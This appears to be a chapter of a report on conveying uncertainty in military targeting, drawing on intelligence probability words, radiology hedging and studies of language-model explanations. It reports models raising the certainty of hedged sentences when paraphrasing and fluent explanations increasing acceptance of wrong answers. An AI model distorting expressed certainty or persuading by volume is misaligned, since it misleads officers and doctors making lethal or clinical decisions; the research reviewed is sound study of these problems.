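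Both agencies also separate likelihood from confidence, meaning how sound the basis for the judgement is. A classifier tested on thousands of similar contacts and one being used in new waters can both produce a score of 0.72, which translates to "likely", but the second score deserves lower confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it.

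### How analysts read the words

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested whether readers follow the official meanings of probability words. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets three charts, each linking 12 people to an insurgent group. One chart labelled the links with English probability words, another varied their darkness, and the third varied their thickness. Participants estimated how likely each person was to belong to the group.

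Their median reading of "likely" was 70%, so the word would convey track 4127's score well to a typical reader. But their median for "remote chance" was 30%, six times the official maximum and higher than the 10% they gave "highly unlikely", which is supposed to mean a higher probability. They put "realistic possibility" at 60%, although the British scale defines it as below 50%. Defence Intelligence, the UK's military intelligence organisation, has used that phrase in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

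Individuals differed far more than these medians suggest. The highest and lowest readings of the same term were 64 percentage points apart on average across the eight terms. One officer in a crew could therefore badly misread a word that works well on average.

Dhami and colleagues measured how closely participants' estimates rose with the intended probability, with 1 as a perfect score. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. Words were significantly better than thickness, but their lead over darkness could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Four links in each chart were repeats, and participants gave the same estimate both times in 84% of cases with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness.

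The scoring somewhat favoured the pictures. The researchers hadn't told participants whether a darker line meant a higher or lower probability, so they gave full credit for either reading. About a fifth of participants took lighter lines to mean a higher probability. That misreading would be dangerous on a ship, though a legend or brief training should prevent it. Participants could also compare shades because they saw all the lines at once, which an officer looking at one grey symbol cannot do. The paper reports that estimates rose 54% more unevenly with thickness than with darkness, but its figures (0.121 and 0.104) give a difference of 16%.

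The study had no numerical condition, so it can't show whether "72%" would have worked better than any of the three. It also doesn't show what analysts would do with their estimates.

Better words might help. PHIA says that its terms match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible, which is hard to reconcile with how participants read "remote chance". Their first language was Dutch, but Ho, Budescu and colleagues had earlier found that British and Canadian analysts overestimated the same term, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). The researchers built word lists from the way readers already use the terms, and readers understood these better than the official US and British lists. Agencies can also print the probability range beside each word. According to Dhami and colleagues, measures like this have improved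 agreement moderately, but some readers ignore them.

### When officials get numbers

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look too precise. If so, numbers might make officials too ready to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers of about colonel's rank. The officials judged fictional operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances stated in words or as percentages.

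Numbers did not make the officials more willing to act. Among the 199 who judged only the rescue, average support for it was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials judged three operations, and the overall difference in their support between words and numbers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

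The greater caution may simply reflect how the researchers converted words into numbers. In the numerical version of the rescue, they replaced an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians with a 35% risk. That fits their scale, but research they cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officials who saw numbers may therefore have considered a mission with twice the risk to civilians that officials who saw words imagined. This difference could also have hidden any tendency for numbers to encourage action.

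Officials did worse when they had to produce numbers themselves. The 208 officials estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven fixed phrases. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap shrank to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by their ordinary meanings, and there was no significant gap among the better half of the officials.

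The researchers had also rounded the percentages to match the seven phrases before scoring them, which made the comparison fairer but removed any benefit of finer numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) looked for that benefit in 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that the forecasts became less accurate when their numbers were rounded to categories like the official ones.

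For targeting, these results support keeping the number. A classifier has already produced 0.72, so nobody has to invent a percentage, and replacing it with "likely" only discards information. People who must supply their own estimates may need practice. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty.

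### Reasons, arithmetic and hidden advice

Probability words are easy to use and fit naturally into an explanation, but a number can fit too, as in "There is a 72% chance that the aircraft is hostile, mainly because it has not answered IFF." *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared written, spoken and graphical forecasts of a night's lowest temperature. People made the soundest decisions with text and graphics, although those who read text were less confident in their decisions. The text contained numbers alongside hedges such as "might be around", so the result supports combining numbers with words.

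Numbers are also easier to calculate with. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, by Mandel and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people, including intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. They were more accurate with exact numbers than with words. Ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" had no such advantage, which suggests that printing the official range beside "likely" may not help someone combining several judgements.

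The vagueness of probability words grows quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. In the story about a silent attacker with a long-range weapon, the three probabilities were 0.72, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.29. If a report called them "likely", "very likely" and a "roughly even chance", the US bands would allow any product from about 0.20 to 0.42.

Words can also exaggerate a disagreement. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In facing national security dilemmas, CIA puts probabilities into words* (2014). On the US scale, they would have written "likely" and "unlikely", which sound contradictory. Two analysts with estimates of 56% and 79% would differ by more, but both would write "likely".

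More worryingly, words can carry advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. If the aircraft has a 28% chance of being innocent, an officer could write that there is "some chance" it is innocent, which suggests holding fire, or that it is "unlikely" to be innocent, which suggests firing.

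Writers seem to exploit the flexibility of probability words. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* that people strategically choose words over numbers when they want to persuade. A staff officer who wants a strike approved has the same incentive to use words.

### "Likely" in a language model's answer

When a language model writes "likely", the word could correspond to any of three figures. It might reflect a score in the data, such as track 4127's 0.72. It might reflect the model's internal confidence, which researchers can estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Or it might match the model's accuracy, the share of its "likely" statements that turn out to be true. These figures can differ because the model learned the word from many writers who, like Kent's colleagues, used such terms for very different odds.

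*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' wording matches their internal confidence. Across many models and sets of questions, it largely did not. Ordinary instructions to express uncertainty helped only slightly. More elaborate instructions, based on how people reflect on their own thinking, improved the match by up to 61%.

Wording can match a model's internal confidence and still be inaccurate. A model that can't find the transponder report might answer "hostile" every time, so firm wording would match its internal confidence perfectly even if the aircraft were an airliner. Liu and colleagues also found that methods for aligning confidence with accuracy can make the wording a worse guide to internal confidence. So when a vendor says that its model hedges appropriately, a buyer should ask whether the vendor compared the wording with the model's internal confidence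 or with its accuracy.

Telling a model to follow Directive 203 only helps it choose the right word for a probability it already has. If the model receives the 0.72, it can look up "likely", though ordinary software could do that more reliably. But if the model adds a judgement of its own, such as whether the pilot is silent on purpose, it must first estimate the probability, and the directive's list of terms doesn't help with that.

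Training can address the estimate itself. Models often learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so they lose nothing by sounding certain about a guess. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a numerical confidence, q, with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average penalty is

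p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 72% chance of being right, claiming 95% costs about 0.25 on average, and claiming 72% costs about 0.20. Models trained this way were much better calibrated and no less accurate, even on kinds of questions outside their training. Ordinary reward training made calibration worse.

This is encouraging, but the models learned to state numbers, and turning those numbers into words would bring back the problem of how people interpret the words. The method also needs many examples with known answers, and a navy has few past contacts with confirmed identities. Even numbers need checking in each new setting, since the more confident agent in the quiz study by Gor and colleagues was sometimes the wrong one.

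Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these failure rates may be out of date. A navy could check its own model by collecting past statements that used each probability word and counting how many were true. With 100 "likely" statements, the measured share would typically be within four or five percentage points of the real share. Comparing the words matters just as much, because if 72% of the "likely" statements and 74% of the "almost certain" ones were true, officers would learn almost nothing from the model's choice of word.

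## Hedging in radiology reports

For more than a century, radiologists have written prose reports interpreting scans for other doctors. Those doctors then decide whether to operate, prescribe a drug or order another test, much as a commander decides what to do after reading a paragraph about an aircraft. Hospitals often find out later what was wrong with the patient, so researchers can compare the radiologist's words with the diagnosis.

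### Findings, impressions and hedges

A radiology report usually has two parts. The findings describe the images, for example an appendix seven millimetres wide. The conclusion, or impression, gives the radiologist's view of what the findings mean. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, warns that busy doctors are sure to read only the conclusion, particularly if the report is long. In a French survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (2026), 55.7% of doctors copied the conclusion word for word and 39.5% reworded or shortened it. A doubt that appears only in the findings may therefore not reach the next doctor.

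In the impression section of a report, radiologists express doubt in many ways. "Consistent with" can mean that a diagnosis is nearly certain, or only that the images don't contradict it. The invented paragraph about track 4127 is ambiguous in the same way when it calls the aircraft's behaviour "consistent with a hostile approach". "Suspicious for" usually means that the images are worrying enough to investigate. "Cannot exclude" gives almost no information about probability, since a radiologist can truthfully write it whether the chance of disease is 1% or 60%.

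Some hedges are easy to miss. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, lists "no fracture identified" among phrases that make a report less certain. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) gives the example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". This leaves open whether there are clots in the lungs' smaller arteries, even though it sounds like good news.

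Radiologists sometimes hedge for reasons other than unclear images. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) argues that doctors already know no scan can rule out a disease with certainty, and that a radiologist who writes this down is partly shifting legal responsibility to those doctors. McCoubrie distinguishes such evasion from honestly reporting doubt, and cites evidence that evasion does not protect radiologists from liability.

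### How far doctors agree on the phrases

In 2003 Khorasani, Bates and colleagues asked radiologists and the doctors who order scans to rank 15 common phrases by certainty, and found poor agreement. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* (2018) builds on that work by counting such phrases in 5,598 abdominal reports from one hospital. At least one appeared in 2,071 reports, but only 119 of these (6%) used "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely", the phrases whose meanings doctors largely agree on. Those phrases belong near the ends of the certainty scale, so a radiologist who thought a diagnosis was 60% likely had no phrase with a largely agreed meaning.

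Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was low, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the two groups' averages were close for most terms. "Suggestive", for example, averaged 7.80 among radiologists and 7.59 among referring doctors. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 6.93 among radiologists and 7.79 among referring doctors. Referring doctors ranked "probably" only slightly higher, at 8.03, so they may read a mild "possible" as a fairly strong warning.

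Individuals differed much more than the two professions. Radiologists' ranks for "compatible" ran from 1 to 10, although someone who ranked it 1 may have misread the scale. *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven US academic centres, found the same pattern when doctors assigned percentages to phrases. Radiologists and emergency doctors differed little on average, but answers within each group ranged widely. The Dutch intelligence analysts tested by Dhami and colleagues also varied widely, so the problem is probably not limited to medicine.

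### What happens after a hedged report

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, compared the wording of 983 reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. CT scans build a detailed picture from many X-rays. One researcher sorted the reports by their impressions alone:

| Wording of the impression | Reports | Patients who had appendicitis |
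| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative, such as "normal appendix" | 479 | 0.8% |
| Indeterminate, such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded" | 152 | 35.5% |
| Positive, such as "likely" or "consistent with" | 352 | 95.2% |

The radiologists' wording was therefore a good guide to which patients had the disease. Two other radiologists then read the indeterminate reports, without looking at the scans, and decided that 33 of them meant "negative". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. In one case they took "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded" to describe a normal appendix. The original radiologists had apparently been surer than their impressions suggested. Part of the reclassification, though, comes from the study's method, because the first researcher had instructions to choose "indeterminate" whenever the wording was unclear.

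Of the 119 patients whose reports stayed indeterminate, 73 had surgery for presumed appendicitis, and at least 20 of them did not have appendicitis. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise wording may have led to some unnecessary operations. But these reports still seemed uncertain after the rereading, and 53 of the 119 patients did have appendicitis, so real doubt about the scans could explain the operations just as well.

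Doctors who receive an uncertain report may also settle on a default. Westafer, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism*, interviewed 42 US emergency and hospital doctors about scans that didn't settle whether a patient had a blood clot in the lungs. The doctors often defaulted to blood thinners and left further tests to whoever treated the patient next. They saw this use of blood thinners as "erring on the side of caution", although the drugs can cause serious bleeding. On a warship, "caution" is even more ambiguous, since one officer might take it to mean holding fire and another to mean shooting before an attacker can.

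Most of these doctors resisted having the uncertainty put in numbers, and many worried that a number would leave them without a clear course of action. Their worry is reasonable, because a doctor who knows there is a 30% chance of a clot still has to decide whether to treat it. The same is true when the wording is vague, though it may be less obvious.

McCoubrie cites research in which doctors were more likely to follow a radiologist's recommendation when it was stated in absolute terms. Absolute wording helps patients when the recommendation is right, but presumably also makes doctors more likely to follow a wrong one.

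### Comparing phrases with later evidence

A hospital can check the calibration of a phrase much as an engineer checks a classification score. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) did this with 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, treating the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the answer.

Wang and colleagues took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists by Shinagare and colleagues, which gave a spread of probabilities for each one. They kept the whole spread instead of reducing "likely" to a single figure. Radiologists were underconfident with phrases such as "possibly", because the conditions were present more often than the phrase implied, and overconfident with phrases such as "likely", because the conditions were present less often. The pattern varied by disease and by radiologist.

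Their software then looked for better phrases. For each phrase and possible replacement, it calculated:

cost of swap = (calibration error after the swap − current calibration error) / share of statements that use the original phrase.

A negative cost means the swap improves calibration. The software chose a set of swaps with a low total cost while limiting how much the mix of phrases changed. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, it recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". Calibration improved on reports the software had not used to choose the swaps.

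Replacing both "present" and "likely" with "may" would also hide which patients the radiologist was surer about, which may worsen discrimination. The diagnoses used as correct answers in the study were imperfect, because a small language model extracted them from CT reports, which contain hedges of their own. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether radiologists would accept the suggestions or could change their habits.

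A navy could use the same method to correct a language model's wording, and it wouldn't have to overcome anyone's writing habits. But it would have to reject any change that made strong and weak recommendations sound alike.

### Standard phrases and structured reports

In 2009, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center developed a fixed list of phrases for expressing certainty: "consistent with" (above 90%), "suspicious for" or "probable" (about 75%), "possible" (about 50%), "less likely" (about 25%) and "unlikely" (below 10%). Panicek and Hricak explain in *How sure are you, doctor?* that the hospital prints the list in every report so readers don't have to memorise it. On this scale, track 4127's score of 0.72 would translate to "suspicious for" or "probable" hostile aircraft.

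Silva and colleagues write that introducing this list took five years and required a change of culture, but ended in broad approval. In their own survey, a standard list was welcomed by 86% of referring doctors, who have to interpret the words, and 68% of radiologists, who would have to give up their own. McCoubrie notes that such lists are still not widely used.

Structured reports go further and give each topic a fixed place, often with set choices. *US perspective* (Vargas, 2015) summarises several studies that favour them. Radiologists and referring doctors were more satisfied with structured cancer reports than with free prose. In another study, readers of heart scans agreed better on how many arteries were seriously narrowed when software made them name each one. These results concern satisfaction and consistency, which do not necessarily improve patients' recovery.

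Structured reports also have drawbacks. McCoubrie warns that they can be too long, retain false statements from the template, and split up related observations that a radiologist should explain together. The last problem would affect track 4127 if "transponder" and "navigation" had separate boxes and there was nowhere to describe an electrical fault affecting both. A survey of nearly 70 emergency department staff, described by Radiology Business, found strong demand for structured reports, but its author expected some radiologists to prefer the autonomy of free prose.

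The appendicitis study shows that replacing the radiologist's conclusion with fixed rules can leave more cases in doubt. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues applied a scheme based on the appendix's width and three signs of inflammation. It put 46.1% of cases in the middle categories with a six-millimetre cut-off and 27.9% with a seven-millimetre one, compared with 15.5% for the original reports. None of the 201 patients classed as negative with the six-millimetre cut-off had appendicitis, but it ruled out so few patients that nearly half were left in doubt. The radiologists could weigh signs together and consider details outside the list.

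### Codes that come with a next step

Breast imaging deals with the doctors' complaint about numbers by attaching an action to each range. The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, gives each mammogram a category. In its fifth edition, from 2013, the main ones are:

| Category | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: incomplete | Not yet assessed | More images or a comparison with old ones |
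| 1 or 2: negative or benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: probably benign | Above 0% and up to 2% | Another scan soon, typically in six months |
| 4: suspicious | Above 2% and below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Category 4 works even though it is very wide, because the decision is to biopsy throughout the range. Radiologists can also divide it into three. A biopsy removes a small piece of tissue for testing, so it does far less harm than a missed cancer. Under the expected-harm formula given earlier for a missile shot, a threshold of 2% is right if missing a cancer is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

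The comparable step for track 4127 is a radio call or a check with another sensor, which the crew could justify at a low probability of attack. Firing needs a separate and much higher threshold. A code that turned "suspicious" directly into "engage" would lack the safeguard in BI-RADS, where a suspicious finding leads to a biopsy before any treatment.

Category 0 is useful too, because it distinguishes missing information from an intermediate probability. A contact with no usable radar reading and one with conflicting readings might both get a score of 0.5, but the first may only need another reading.

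Official wording can still mislead. *Potential miscommunication of risk in American College of Radiology Prostate Imaging* examines PI-RADS, a similar system for prostate scans. The PI-RADS label "equivocal" corresponds to an 11% chance of clinically significant cancer, and "likely" to 37%, well below the official US intelligence range for "likely". The paper recommends revising the labels or printing the estimated risk beside them, ideally based on the hospital's or radiologist's own results, and cites BI-RADS as a better example.

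### When a language model rewrites the report

Language models can remove a radiologist's hedge even when the user only wants simpler wording. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplify them for patients. In one example, a radiologist named a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and a model presented it as the explanation.

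The models changed the expressed certainty of between 24% and 38% of the sentences they paraphrased. Four of the five raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty, and the largest Claude model tested, Opus 4.7, raised it in 17% of sentences.

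These rates overstate the problem in ordinary reports, because the researchers chose half of the sentences because they contained hedges. When models rewrote the full findings sections of reports that contained some uncertainty, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty. Even at a rate of 3% per sentence, a ten-sentence report has a 26% chance of containing at least one change, if the changes are independent.

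Another language model judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. People disagree a lot on such comparisons, but on 240 pairs of texts this model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical person did. Its judgements are therefore good enough to show a trend, though a reader might not notice every change it counted.

Telling the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. In a test on scientific sentences, adding that instruction and two others cut the share of distorted paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The remaining distortions raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average bias nearly disappeared even though individual sentences were often still wrong. A vendor's average score could hide these errors.

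Hospitals can check AI-written reports before anyone relies on them. AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a Stanford scheme that grades them on clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. Lay readers and radiologists agreed almost perfectly on the reports' overall safety. A planning staff could review a model's paragraphs in a similar way, but a watch officer has no time to wait for a second reader.

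A rewritten report is easier to check than one drafted from an image, because the radiologist's original sentence shows how sure they were. The closest equivalent in a targeting interface is an agent's condensed version of an analyst's report or another model's summary. If the interface kept the original sentence one click away, an officer could see whether "may be a launcher" had become "is a launcher".

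### From the hospital to the warship

The findings about wording should apply fairly well to military targeting, since officers, like doctors, have to turn ordinary phrases into probabilities. How readers then act depends more on their circumstances, which differ between medicine and targeting in several ways.

Hospitals often learn later whether a radiologist was right, for example when a pathologist examines a removed appendix. A strike, by contrast, may destroy the evidence or leave it in enemy territory. Even hospitals don't always get confirmation. *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up* (2026) reports that 195 patients whose scans had unexpectedly shown a lung clot never had a confirming scan. A navy may find it easiest to check the contacts it did not fire on, since an airliner eventually lands at an airport. But these would tend to be the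 less suspicious contacts, so the navy would also need exercises in which instructors know every contact's identity.

A radiology report also has an identifiable author. The American College of Radiology treats interpretation as the act of an individual and says that only physicians should do it. A surgeon can call the radiologist with questions and learn over the years which colleagues write "possible" more readily than others. A language model can answer questions about its paragraph, but it cannot take responsibility for the answers, and the way it hedges may change with the next update. It has one less motive for defensive hedging because it has no career to protect. However, a vendor worried about blame could produce the same kind of hedging by instructing the model to add "civilian aircraft cannot be excluded" to every recommendation.

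The largest difference may be time, since a doctor can often repeat a scan or watch a patient overnight, while track 4127 will be overhead in seven minutes. Even doctors seem to rely less on the written report in a crisis. Half of those in the French survey said that in a life-threatening emergency they review the images with the radiologist before deciding, and only 4.4% wait for the final report. For a watch officer, the equivalent would be speaking briefly with the radar operator.

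Finally, a radiologist looking for appendicitis doesn't face deliberate deception, but a navy may, because an attacker can imitate an airliner by flying along an air route. A hospital that has checked what "likely" means in its reports can therefore expect the result to hold for a while, whereas a navy would have to check again whenever an enemy changed tactics.

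## Telling weak recommendations from strong ones

An officer who knows the official range for "likely" still has to decide how far to trust the paragraph around it. Critics of chat interfaces argue that the paragraph makes this harder. A staff officer with thin evidence tends to write a short or halting summary, but a language model asked for reasons will write an orderly paragraph whether the case is weak or strong. The critics say readers take polish, length and detail as signs of a strong case, as they often were when a person had to do the work. Readers therefore become more confident in both weak and strong recommendations, and the difference in their confidence between the two shrinks.

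This is the objection from uniform fluency. There is fairly good evidence that prose raises an officer's confidence in recommendations, but the evidence that it shrinks the gap in confidence between weak and strong ones is more mixed, and depends on what the officer would have seen instead.

### Twenty-one pairs

Suppose an officer reviews ten recommendations, seven sound and three unsound. "Sound" here means that the recommended label is right. Experiments use the same shortcut, although a weak case can turn out right by luck. The officer rates trust in each recommendation from 1 to 10. These invented ratings compare a display of facts and scores with a set of paragraphs:

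| Display | Trust in the seven sound ones | Trust in the three unsound ones | Average trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and scores | 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 4, 3 | 6.0 |
| Paragraphs | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 7 | 7.9 |

Each sound recommendation forms a pair with each unsound one, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Discrimination is the share of pairs in which the officer trusts the sound one more, with ties counting as half:

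facts and scores: (18 + ½ × 2) / 21 ≈ 0.90

paragraphs: (9 + ½ × 8) / 21 ≈ 0.62.

With the paragraphs, average trust is almost two points higher, but discrimination has fallen most of the way to chance. If the officer accepts everything rated 7 or higher, they accept four recommendations with the facts and scores, all of them sound, and ten with the paragraphs, including all three unsound ones. The officer decides correctly seven times out of ten with either display, so a navy that measured only accuracy would miss that the three mistakes have changed from rejecting sound recommendations to accepting unsound ones.

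A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. The officer would have to require a score of 9 to exclude the unsound paragraphs, and would then accept only two sound ones.

If the paragraphs had added two points to every rating, discrimination would have stayed at 0.90 and a stricter threshold would have corrected for the increase. The objection therefore holds only if the paragraphs raise trust in weak recommendations more than in strong ones. This could happen because the strong ones were already rated near the top of the scale, or because the paragraph replaced something that helped readers distinguish weak from strong, such as a score or a visible blank in a checklist.

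### Length and stated uncertainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this measure of discrimination in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most knew too little about the topics to judge the answers without relying on the model's text.

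Participants who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from doubtful ones. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful did not reach the reader.

The researchers then varied the explanations' length and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words and its short ones 34. The barest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer text made people more confident, but discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With every model, people were much more confident in answers when the model said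 it was surer.

The discrimination scores of 0.54 and 0.57 need some care because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was. Anyone who took "I am sure" at face value was following noise, which would pull discrimination towards 0.5 at every length and could have hidden some benefit from longer reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers did not improve, because people who recognised a doubtful answer rarely knew a better one.

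The researchers suggest two reasons why models write so confidently, but did not test either. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed ones, which would teach models to produce them. Or, once a model has written its answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### What the paragraph replaces

The models in those experiments are old. Two newer studies compared answers with and without explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers written by GPT-4o. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked groups of 25 people to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a later model, to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of those answers were wrong.

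In an older experiment relevant to targeting, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked claims designed to fool readers. Some read a GPT-3.5 explanation, while others read the ten Wikipedia passages the model had received, without seeing its verdict.

| Study | What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
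| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| | Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| | Answer and explanation in its favour | 74% | 58% | +16 |
| | Answer with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | +21 |
| Si and colleagues | Passages | 79% | 46% | +33 |
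| | Explanation | 87% | 65% | +22 |
| | Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | +29 |

In both newer studies, people agreed with right and wrong answers more often when an explanation was added to the bare answer, as the objection predicts. But agreement with right answers rose more, so the gap between the two did not shrink. Kim and colleagues have negative figures because they chose questions that most people get wrong. Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. Their figures are consistent with a small benefit, though the improvement in either study could be due to chance.

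When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people with no help. Overall accuracy was still almost equal, at 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, because the model was right often enough to offset these errors. People took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages.

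A better model would make explanations look better still. If a is the model's accuracy and readers behave as they did in this experiment, explanations win on average when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a),

which is true above an accuracy of about 70%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, explanation readers would score 84% and passage readers 78%. A navy comparing those averages would choose the explanations, and its officers would still accept about two thirds of the wrong ones. For a decision to fire, those few cases could matter more than the average.

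The objection is therefore strongest when a paragraph replaces records the officer could have examined, and weaker when the alternative is a red symbol and the word "hostile". Even then, a paragraph may do harm. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants using the language-model chat accepted wrong advice more often than right advice.

### Surer but no more accurate

Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their decisions without improving those decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students tried to choose the missing panel in patterns of shapes. They first answered alone, then could revise their choice after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence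 rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

That rise is small, and some of the explanations were heatmaps instead of text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a larger one among 28 people who tried to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for part of the increase. An officer who reacted the same way would feel much surer of what might change the label on track 4127 but would be hardly any better at predicting it.

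Neither result settles how well people discriminate between their reliable and unreliable answers. Their average confidence can rise with no gain in accuracy while they remain just as good at ranking their answers from most to least reliable.

### How persuasive current models are

If readers respond to the amount of detail in a case, current models have a large advantage over human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared six AI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in conversations about British policy. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, although the debaters had picked the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses.

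Quantity seems to explain most of the models' advantage over human debaters. A typical reply from a model had 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater's had 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

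Readers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The models used fewer intensifying words than people did, so emphatic language wasn't the cause, and an instruction to avoid words like "clearly" would probably not make a targeting model much less persuasive. A word limit might, but it would weaken sound and unsound recommendations alike, which lowers trust without necessarily making them easier to tell apart.

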